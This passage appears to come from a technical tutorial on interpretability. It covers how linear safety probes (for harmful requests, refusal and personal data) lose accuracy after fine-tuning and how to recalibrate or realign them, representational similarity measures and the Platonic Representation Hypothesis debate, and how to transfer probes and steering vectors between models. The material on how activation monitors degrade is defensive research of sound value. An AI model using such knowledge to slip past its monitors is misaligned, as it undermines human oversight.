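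The fall occurred between two releases of Mistral's chat model. The probe flagged 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% afterwards, although its AUC changed by only 0.004. Eight of the ten rises come from comparisons in which Shire and Kim gave all models plain text without the usual chat formatting, so rises may be less common in normal use.

Developers can check the threshold by running stored harmless texts through the new model and counting how many the probe flags. They can correct it by moving the threshold to the score that only 1% of these texts reach, which is about the tenth-highest score in a set of 1,000. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this correction, it brought the average share of harmless prompts flagged to within 4% of the target. The texts have to resemble those the model receives in use, and a larger sample gives a more reliable result.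 At a true rate of 1%, the probe typically flags 10 texts in a sample of 1,000, give or take about three.

A corrected threshold doesn't restore lost accuracy. In the Mistral example with the large rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with the corrected threshold. Duan's probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

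### Step 2: Find out whether the information moved or disappeared

If the old probe has become less accurate, train a fresh one on the new model's activations, using the same labelled training texts, layer and settings. Then compare the two probes on the test texts:

recovery = (fresh AUC − stale AUC) / (AUC before the update − stale AUC)

Suppose the old probe's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and the fresh probe reaches 0.947. The recovery is 0.147 / 0.15 = 0.98, so the layer still contains nearly all the information, but the old probe uses the wrong direction. If the fresh probe had also scored 0.80, a linear probe could no longer recover the missing information from that layer. In 42 cells that Duan examined this way, the median recovery was 0.981.

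The comparison can mislead because fine-tuning may have strengthened some other feature that accompanies the property, and a fresh probe might read that feature instead. It therefore helps to test the fresh probe on texts from a different source. Fine-tuning can also make the property itself easier to read. Fresh probes on all eight of Tsatsos's fine-tuned models had a higher AUC than the original probes on their base models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on OLMo-3 7B and 32B after post-training, whatever the number of labels. A probe may therefore be worth retraining even if it has kept its old accuracy.

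In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), an extra training objective made 64 chosen words easy to detect in the activations of Pythia-160M, with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. Dingeto then removed the objective and fine-tuned the model on ordinary text, training fresh probes at several points. Their AUC fell to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and to 0.79–0.81 after 2,000, close to the 0.77–0.79 of a model that had never had the objective. Ordinary fine-tuning can thus remove information that a probe depends on, at least when nothing else in training keeps it readable.

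### Step 3: Map the new activations back

If the information has only moved and labels are available, the fresh probe from step 2 can replace the old one. Realignment is useful when there are too few labels to train a good fresh probe, or when many probes read the same layer, because the same map works for all of them.

Run the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model. For text *i*, call the old activation *h*ᵢ and the new one *h*′ᵢ. The affine map consists of a matrix *A* and a constant vector *c*, and least squares chooses them to minimize the total squared error

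Σᵢ ‖*A h*′ᵢ + *c* − *h*ᵢ‖²

The old probe, with weights *w* and constant *b*, then reads the mapped activation *A h*′ + *c*. Its score is

*w*·(*A h*′ + *c*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h*′ + (*w*·*c* + *b*)

so the repair amounts to a new probe with weights *A*ᵀ*w*. If the update changed every activation from *h* to *Mh*, then *A* is the inverse of *M*, and this is the inverse-transpose rule for probes.

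In the following example, the update rotates a two-dimensional activation space by 60 degrees. The old probe is (1, 0), with no constant. The first three texts are unlabelled and determine the map, and the last is a new text to which the old probe gave a score of 1.

| Text | Old activation | Old score | New activation | Score without repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 2 |
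| Unlabelled | (0, 2) | 0 | (−1.73, 1) | −1.73 | 0 |
| Unlabelled | (−2, −2) | −2 | (0.73, −2.73) | 0.73 | −2 |
| New | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |

Least squares gives the rotation back by 60 degrees, which takes (*x*, *y*) to (0.5*x* + 0.87*y*, −0.87*x* + 0.5*y*), with *c* = 0. This takes (0.5, 0.87) to (1, 0) and returns the score from 0.5 to 1. Equivalently, the repaired probe is (0.5, 0.87), which gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1 after rounding.

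Least squares fits each output separately, so fitting a probe directly to the old probe's scores on the unlabelled texts gives the same repaired probe. Because the old scores take the place of labels, the repaired probe also reproduces the old probe's mistakes.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the map is not unique unless there are more texts than dimensions. With fewer texts, or very similar ones, a common remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in *A*. Some texts should be kept out of the fit to check that the map works on new data.

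### How well realignment works

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71.

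The average results were much better than the standard required. After repair, the AUC was 0.853–0.861 for personal data, compared with 0.855 before the update, and 0.954–0.958 for harmful requests, compared with 0.951. Random rotations made the probes much worse, as did maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, so the correct pairing was essential. Duan does not specify how the maps were fitted, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

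Dingeto obtained similar results with small models. Probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all three models tested. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored full performance in all nine cases. Only three of these cases involved two checkpoints of one model. The other six involved models trained from different random seeds, which is a harder problem.

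A Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections, recovered about half the loss. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or mixing along about 16–64 directions. The estimate of half comes from three pairs of models, only one of which was a case of drift, so it is not a general figure for fine-tuning. Still, the results show that an update can change more than the orientation of the activation space.

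The threshold should be set again after realignment, because it can still be wrong. Shire and Kim tested this in 27 comparisons, including nine LoRA fine-tunes. The share of harmless prompts flagged missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with ridge regression and in 13 with a Procrustes map. One possible reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they are fitted to. If the map explains 81% of the variance in the old scores, their standard deviation shrinks by 10%, and a threshold that flagged 1% of normally distributed scores now flags only about 0.5%.

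### Larger models, reinforcement learning and lost information

The studies by Duan, Dingeto, and Shire and Kim cover realignment only in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Tsatsos and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* report results for 32-billion-parameter models, but these are for unchanged and fresh probes, so they don't show that a map would work at that size.

In public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning seems to move probe directions more than later training stages do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines 7B and 32B OLMo models. In both, the probe direction after supervised fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the directions after later stages, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely changed.

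Long reinforcement learning could be different. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo-3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of probes for that information showed no trend. The study refitted its probes to the new activations, so it cannot tell us whether an old probe would have kept working or whether a map could have repaired it. Shire and Kim also describe a less favourable result from *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 study that carried probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap to a fresh probe, but it sometimes fell short of the fresh probe and sometimes did worse than the unchanged old one.

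Duan's results also don't show how often fine-tuning destroys information, because realignment met the standard in every cell that needed repair. If a fresh probe fails, researchers can still try other layers or a nonlinear probe. If those fail too, they have to measure the property from the model's inputs and outputs.

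## Measuring whether two models represent the same inputs alike

The maps that repair a probe mostly connect two versions of the same model. Separately trained models may differ in both width and coordinates, but researchers can compare them by running both on the same inputs. They check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. To compare a language model with a vision model, they give the first a caption and the second the image it describes.

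### Three measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, starts from dot products between inputs. Run *n* inputs through both models and subtract each model's average activation. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j* in one model, and *L*ᵢⱼ the same product in the other. Both tables have *n* rows and *n* columns, whatever the widths of the models. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

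CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖)

Here ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The mutual nearest neighbours method finds the *k* inputs closest to each input in each model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. If the models agree on three of an input's ten neighbours, that input scores 0.3.

The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after both are scaled to the same total length and the Procrustes map is applied. A distance of zero means that the two sets have the same shape.

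Suppose model A's activations on four inputs are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), the corners of a rectangle. The table compares A with three versions of a model B.

| Model B's activations | CKA | Neighbours in common (*k* = 1) | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A's, with the first coordinate tripled | 0.98 | 1 | 0.30 |
| A's, with the second coordinate tripled | 0.62 | 0 | 0.51 |

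All three measures ignore rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale. Mutual nearest neighbours also ignores any distortion that leaves each input's closest neighbours the same. Tripling the first coordinate makes the rectangle longer without changing which corners are closest, but tripling the second makes the short side the long one. (The example uses straight-line distance. Many studies first scale every activation to length 1, and the average activation then affects the result unless one subtracts it.)

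None of the three ignores every invertible linear map, although such a map can leave a network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues explain that a measure that did so would be useless for wide models. With 1,000 inputs and at least 1,000 independent dimensions, a linear map can turn any set of activations exactly into any other. Canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that ignores all such maps, therefore gives every pair of these models a perfect score. They also observed that the activations of networks trained from different random seeds vary most along similar directions, so the relative amount of variation along each direction carries information. In their tests, CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks, but the older measures could not.

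### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These measures are central to a dispute about whether all capable models end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that the representations of different networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if the networks differ in training goals, training data and modality (the kind of input, such as images or text). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

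Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that representations were more alike among models that did well on a wide range of tasks than among weaker models. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and counted mutual nearest neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more like those of the vision models. Language models whose representations were more like those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and maths.

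They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger models can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, so large models should not use their extra capacity to build needlessly different ones.

Huh and colleagues describe one candidate for the end point in an idealized world where images and sentences are one-to-one records of the same events. In this world, a model trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs gives two observations a dot product equal to their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how often two observations occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10%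 of moments, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is log 5, or about 1.6. This number is the same for pictures and for words, so vision and language models would learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions do not correspond one-to-one. A picture cannot convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption always omits some of what a photograph shows. The highest agreement they found between vision and language models was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

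### Chance levels

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would get. For unrelated random activations with *n* inputs and *d* dimensions, ordinary linear CKA is about *d*/(*d* + *n*), or 0.8 with 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

The high score comes from the diagonals of the two tables. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, an input's product with itself is about *d*, while its product with another input is random, with a typical size of √*d*. The *n* diagonal entries therefore contribute about *nd*² to the sum of *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ, and the products of the other entries cancel out. In the denominator, the squares of all the entries add up to about *nd*² + *n*²*d*, so the score is about *d*/(*d* + *n*).

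Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average for randomly paired inputs, √(*P*₁*P*₂)/(*n* − 1). *P* is a model's effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the sum of *K*'s diagonal entries, divided by ‖*K*‖². For the random data above, *P* is 800 in each model, and the formula again gives 0.8.

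The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, regardless of the models' widths. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01, so the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is well above chance.

Searching for the best-matching layers raises scores further. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which would be above the average even if the scores reflected only chance. Larger models usually have wider activations and more layers, so their scores can rise for two reasons unrelated to convergence.

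### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs. If the study reports the best pair of layers, this score is the maximum over all pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption is paired with a random image. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers.
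3. Do this a few hundred times. Combine the shuffled scores with the real one and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
4. If the real score *s* is above the threshold, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.04/0.19 = 0.21. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.28/0.98 = 0.29, so the pair with the much lower raw score shows more agreement beyond chance.

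Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 captioned images from the original study. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on these neighbourhoods.

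### Replies to the Aristotelian hypothesis

In reply, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) tries to explain why models would share neighbourhoods but not distances. It treats each activation as a sum of directions for an object's attributes, as in the linear representation hypothesis. An object has the same attributes for every model, but their directions and strengths depend on the architecture and training. Two pictures that share many attributes, such as "dog", "grass" and "ball", would then be neighbours in every good model, but the distance between them would vary from one model to another.

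As a test, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models with at most 4 billion parameters. On samples of 1,000 captioned photographs, the sparse features usually had more neighbours in common than the original activations did, especially between models of different modalities. This fits the explanation, but some of the gain may come from removing what most inputs have in common rather than from separating the attributes. Bangachev and colleagues dropped features that fired on more than 10% of the inputs, and they also found that subtracting the average activation increases agreement for every pair of models.

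They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement is roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency, as one would expect if models estimate each word's representation from a limited number of examples. A low score can therefore result from the choice of inputs as well as from differences between the models.

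Bangachev and colleagues object to the use of random data to explain why wider models score higher. Wider models have room for attribute directions that overlap less, which could make their representations truly more similar. This is a reason to be cautious about the formula *d*/(*d* + *n*), but it doesn't undermine calibration, because shuffling uses the models' real activations and doesn't assume they are random.

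*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and counts only which inputs are linked, while CKA is global and also depends on the sizes of the similarities. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common is a global measure that ignores distances. Over the same 204 pairs, this share stayed above chance after calibration, generally rose with model size, and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours.

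They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link less weight the more its normalized lengths in the two models differ. A link whose lengths differ by 10% gets a weight of 0.91 in the mildest version, 0.39 in the next, and almost zero in the third. Across the three versions, the local score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. The third version's scores are low partly because it requires lengths to agree to within about 1%. The scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, which matters more for the dispute. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

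Shi and colleagues weaken the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and across their 136 pairs of models, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. In at least 93% of pairs, the trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the number of these shared links did not clearly increase with model size.

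Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that global convergence is absent. When a study reports the best pair of layers, the layers with the highest chance level determine the shuffled threshold, and these need not be the layers that match best. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. The table shows the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

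| Family | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated trend did not change direction in any of the four families. The evidence for a trend is limited, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each cover only three model sizes.

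How the activations are prepared matters just as much. Huh and colleagues limit extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. With that limit, scores for BLOOMZ's middle layer rose with model size (correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours). Without it, they fell (−1.00 and −0.92). Very large activations of the kind that Delisle and Tan studied may explain the reversal. Whether models converge globally therefore remains unsettled, and even the trend in neighbourhoods depends on whether extreme values are limited.

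### Larger and more varied data

The studies so far mostly use about 1,000 image–caption pairs, so an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pairs instead. With that many candidates, two models might find good but different matches. For a captioned picture of a car, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model might find a caption about the same make.

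Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement remained stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the data instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Two vision models or two language models still scored 0.35–0.62 on the larger sets, so the measure doesn't collapse for every pair of models. With a million pairs and ten neighbours, better language models no longer agreed more with the vision model. Agreement also fell for text with video and text with audio, using up to 100,000 pairs.

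Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 256 to 16,384 photographs. Each doubling of the data cut vision–language agreement by about a third. Agreement between two vision models fell by about 14%, and agreement between Pythia models trained from different seeds hardly fell. They note that adding data while keeping *k* fixed tests agreement at ever shorter distances. The fall therefore suggests that the models share broad categories but differ in detail, which is consistent with the higher scores on small samples. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise describes fine-grained vision–language agreement as limited but above chance.

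Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of different lengths for a set of labelled photographs and compared vision–language similarity scores with those between two vision models. More detailed captions raised the vision–language scores, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words. At that length, CKA was 83–92% of its score for two vision models, while a rank correlation of all pairwise distances was only 51–58% of its score. CKA is higher because it depends mainly on a few directions with large variance, which here separate broad categories.

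Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted the new models' agreement with DINOv2 less well than the average of their agreement scores would have. It partly continued on two older tests of language prediction and common sense. When they gave each image several captions, or each caption several images, the mutual nearest-neighbour score fell again, but they attribute this to the measure, which assumes that each input has exactly one partner.

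### What a score does not establish

A low similarity score doesn't rule out a usable map between two models. In the last row of the rectangle example, CKA is 0.62 and the models have no nearest neighbours in common, but dividing one coordinate by three turns B's activations into A's exactly. Fitting an affine map would recover this rescaling, and a probe transferred through the map would work as well as it did on the original model.

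A high score doesn't guarantee a usable map either. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 93% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-160M. If two models each have such a direction, and the inputs have the same strengths along it in both, CKA is above 0.99 even when everything else is unrelated. A probe for a feature in the other 7% would then have no counterpart in the second model.

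These scores also don't show whether two models compute alike. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, an input at 0 degrees activates one neuron at strength 1. If they all turn by 45 degrees, the same input activates two neurons at 0.71 each. Inputs at 0 and 90 degrees now share an active neuron, so the dot product of their activations rises from 0 to 0.5. For four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, CKA between the two versions is only 0.82, even though a linear readout recovers the input perfectly from both. To compare how models use a direction in activation space, researchers have to change the activations and measure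 the effect on the output.

There is also a philosophical objection to interpreting similarity between models as shared knowledge of the world. If an internal state occurs for horses and also for cows seen in the dark, it might represent "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Finding the same pattern of similarities in a second model doesn't show which. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures like those behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot determine what a state represents, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

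### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Choose the measure by its intended use. CKA is suitable for finding corresponding layers, and mutual nearest neighbours for checking whether two models would return similar search results. Procrustes distance is relevant if the plan is to carry directions over by a rotation. If the plan is to use an affine map, fit one on some inputs and test it on others, because no similarity score can replace that test.

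2. Use enough inputs, of the kind the models will receive. With 4,000 equally varying dimensions, the chance level of ordinary CKA falls to 0.1 only at 36,000 inputs. A corrected version, the subject of *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), has an average chance level of zero and is the better choice for small samples. For mutual nearest neighbours, report both *k* and *n*, and try several values of *k*/*n* to distinguish broad agreement from agreement in detail.

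3. Subtract the average activation and check whether one direction dominates the variance. If it does, repeat the comparison without it. State how the activations were scaled and whether extreme values were limited.

4. Choose the layers before looking at the scores. If the study has to search for the best pair, include the search in every shuffle and report a fixed pair of layers as well.

5. Shuffle at least 200 times and report the raw score, the average shuffled score and the calibrated score. When inputs come in groups, such as several captions for one image, shuffle whole groups, since breaking them up would make the chance level wrong.

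6. Compute the same score for two models that should agree closely, such as two training runs that differ only in their random seed. A score of 0.3 means something different when such a pair reaches 0.35 than when it reaches 0.95.

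## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

No similarity score can show whether a probe or steering vector built for one model will work in another. To find out, researchers have to fit a map between the two models' activation spaces, use it to translate the probe or vector, and test the result in the second model. If this works, they can use the same labelled examples for several models.

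### The procedure

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their method is a good template for carrying a direction from any model A to any model B:

1. Choose one layer in each model, usually at about the same relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose layers 44% of the way through each model.

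2. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models and save the activation at the last token of each text. The models may split a text into different tokens, but both reach its end. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts from Wikipedia.

3. Fit one map from A to B and another from B to A, in the same way as for repairing a stale probe. Sadeghi and Becker fitted affine maps by ridge regression and chose the strength of its penalty on held-out texts. A Procrustes map is the alternative.

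4. Carry the direction into B by the rule for its type, which differs between probes and steering vectors.

5. Compare the carried direction with B's own direction, built from the same labelled examples, and with a random direction.

The comparison uses AUC for probes. Steering vectors are harder to compare, because stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare them at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

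The comparison with a random direction matters because some behaviours change under almost any steering vector. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and inconsistently, its own vector for "unknown" raised the share of such admissions by 30 percentage points, while a random vector raised it by 9.

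### The two transfer rules

Write the map from A to B as *h*_B ≈ *M h*_A + *b* and the reverse map as *h*_A ≈ *N h*_B + *c*. A steering vector δ moves an activation of A from *h*_A to *h*_A + δ. The matching activation of B then moves by

*M*(*h*_A + δ) + *b* − (*M h*_A + *b*) = *M*δ

so a steering vector goes forward through *M*, and the constant cancels out.

A probe *w* reads A's activations, so one has to map B's activations back to A first, as in the repair of a stale probe:

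*w*·*h*_A ≈ *w*·(*N h*_B + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_B + *w*·*c*

A probe therefore goes through the transpose of the *reverse* map, and the constant *w*·*c* affects only the threshold.

The earlier map, *M* = diag(2, 1), doubles the first coordinate. It turns the steering vector (1, 1) into (2, 1) but the probe (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). The table shows the result of applying the steering rule to the probe instead.

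| Text | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B, probe rule | Score in B, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 1) | 4 | 13 |
| Second | (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 4) | 5 | 8 |

The wrong rule reverses the ranking of the two texts. If *M* were a rotation, the two rules would agree, so this reversal could not happen.

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes carried into Gemma by the correct rule kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUC of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, the figure was between −10% and 17%. Using the steering rule for probes by mistake is easier to miss in Llama and Qwen, where the figure was still 62–87%.

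The reverse map should be fitted separately, even when the two models have the same width and *M* is invertible. Suppose a coordinate in A and its counterpart in B both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.7. Least squares gives a slope of 0.7 in each direction, but inverting the forward slope gives 1.43. Inverting *M* therefore exaggerates the directions that it predicts badly.

### Why a linear map might exist

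One argument for a linear map starts from the models' predictions. Let *h* be the final hidden state and *u*ᵧ the output matrix's row for token *y* minus its row for some fixed reference token. The product *h*·*u*ᵧ is then the logarithm of how much more probable *y* is than the reference token. If two models with the same vocabulary give identical probabilities on every text, these products must be equal. Now suppose both models have *d* dimensions, and choose *d* tokens whose vectors *u*ᵧ are linearly independent in each model. With these vectors as the rows of *U*_A and *U*_B,

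*U*_A *h*_A = *U*_B *h*_B, so *h*_B = *U*_B⁻¹ *U*_A *h*_A

The final hidden states are therefore related by an invertible matrix. Such results are called identifiability results because they show how far a model's predictions determine its representations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that this argument allows any invertible matrix, not only a rotation.

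The argument can fail badly for real models, because they never match exactly. Suppose the vectors *u*ᵧ for two tokens are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) in both models. Model A's hidden state is (*s*, *q*), where *q* is 1 for questions and −1 otherwise. Model B's is (*s*, *f*), where *f* is 1 for French text and −1 otherwise. The two models' log-odds differ by at most 0.02, so their predictions are almost the same. Yet if *q* is independent of (*s*, *f*), no map can recover *q* from B's hidden state. Only an exact match would force *q* and *f* to be equal. Similar predictions guarantee similar representations only along directions that affect the predictions enough.

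The argument also covers only the final hidden state, while most probes and steering vectors use earlier layers. For those, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained on similar data share a set of features. If two models give every feature the same strength on every text and differ only in the features' directions, a linear map can carry over whatever the source model's activations preserve, but a small model cannot preserve everything. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B version has 3,584, so the outputs of a linear map from the first to the second span at most 2,304 dimensions of the second.

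As evidence, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the SAE dictionary of the 9B model to that of the 2B model, with 16,384 entries each, and found an error of about 114, which is roughly what chance would produce. If every entry has length 1, as is common, the whole dictionary has length √16,384 = 128. A map with 3,584 inputs can fit 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared length of unrelated entries, leaving an error of √12,800, or about 113. The map also pairs entries by their position in the two dictionaries, although the order of entries is arbitrary. Tests of directions carried from one model to another are better evidence for the hypothesis.

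### Transfer between model families

Sadeghi and Becker report how much of a carried probe's performance survives as

(AUC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUC of B's own probe − 0.5)

There were twelve cases, covering three models and two concepts. Carried probes kept 81–91% in all of them. Carried steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, a lower share than the probe's in eleven cases.

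Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and below 50% as weak. Only one of the twelve cases showed strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering. Two showed strong transfer for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. They therefore describe the difference as a tendency. The cases are also not independent, since each of the three models appears in eight of them.

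The AUC also makes the carried probes look better than they are. If B's own probe has an AUC of 0.97 and the carried one 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the AUC above chance (0.5). But for normally distributed scores, the distance between the classes falls by about a third, from 2.7 to 1.8 standard deviations. Measured by this distance, carried probes kept 65–79% of the separation and beat steering in nine cases instead of eleven.

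Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's activations on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Also fitting the maps on texts about the concept might help, and those texts don't need labels.

Even within one model, the best probe may be a poor steering vector. A good probe avoids directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot, while a steering vector is often the difference between the two classes' average activations. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with this mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference steered the model well but was nearly useless as a probe (AUC 0.60). It is therefore safer to build the two vectors separately in model A and carry each over by its own rule.

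As with model updates, the angle between a transferred direction and the target model's own direction doesn't reliably show whether the transfer worked, so testing is still necessary. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though their cosine similarities with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of the length of Gemma's vector probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

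### The Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow avoid labelled examples altogether by using the words in the models' vocabularies. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction in a given layer that most raises the score of a chosen word. The Jacobian *J* is the matrix that describes how a small change in that layer's activation changes the final hidden state. Murphy and Brostow average it over many texts, and include the effects on later tokens. If *u* is the word's row in the output matrix, its vector in the earlier layer is

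*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*

For example, suppose the later layers double the first coordinate and add half of the second coordinate to it. A small change (*x*, *y*) in the earlier layer then becomes (2*x* + 0.5*y*, *y*) after the last layer. If the row for "dog" is (1, 0), the score of "dog" rises by 2*x* + 0.5*y*, so the vector for "dog" in the earlier layer is (2, 0.5).

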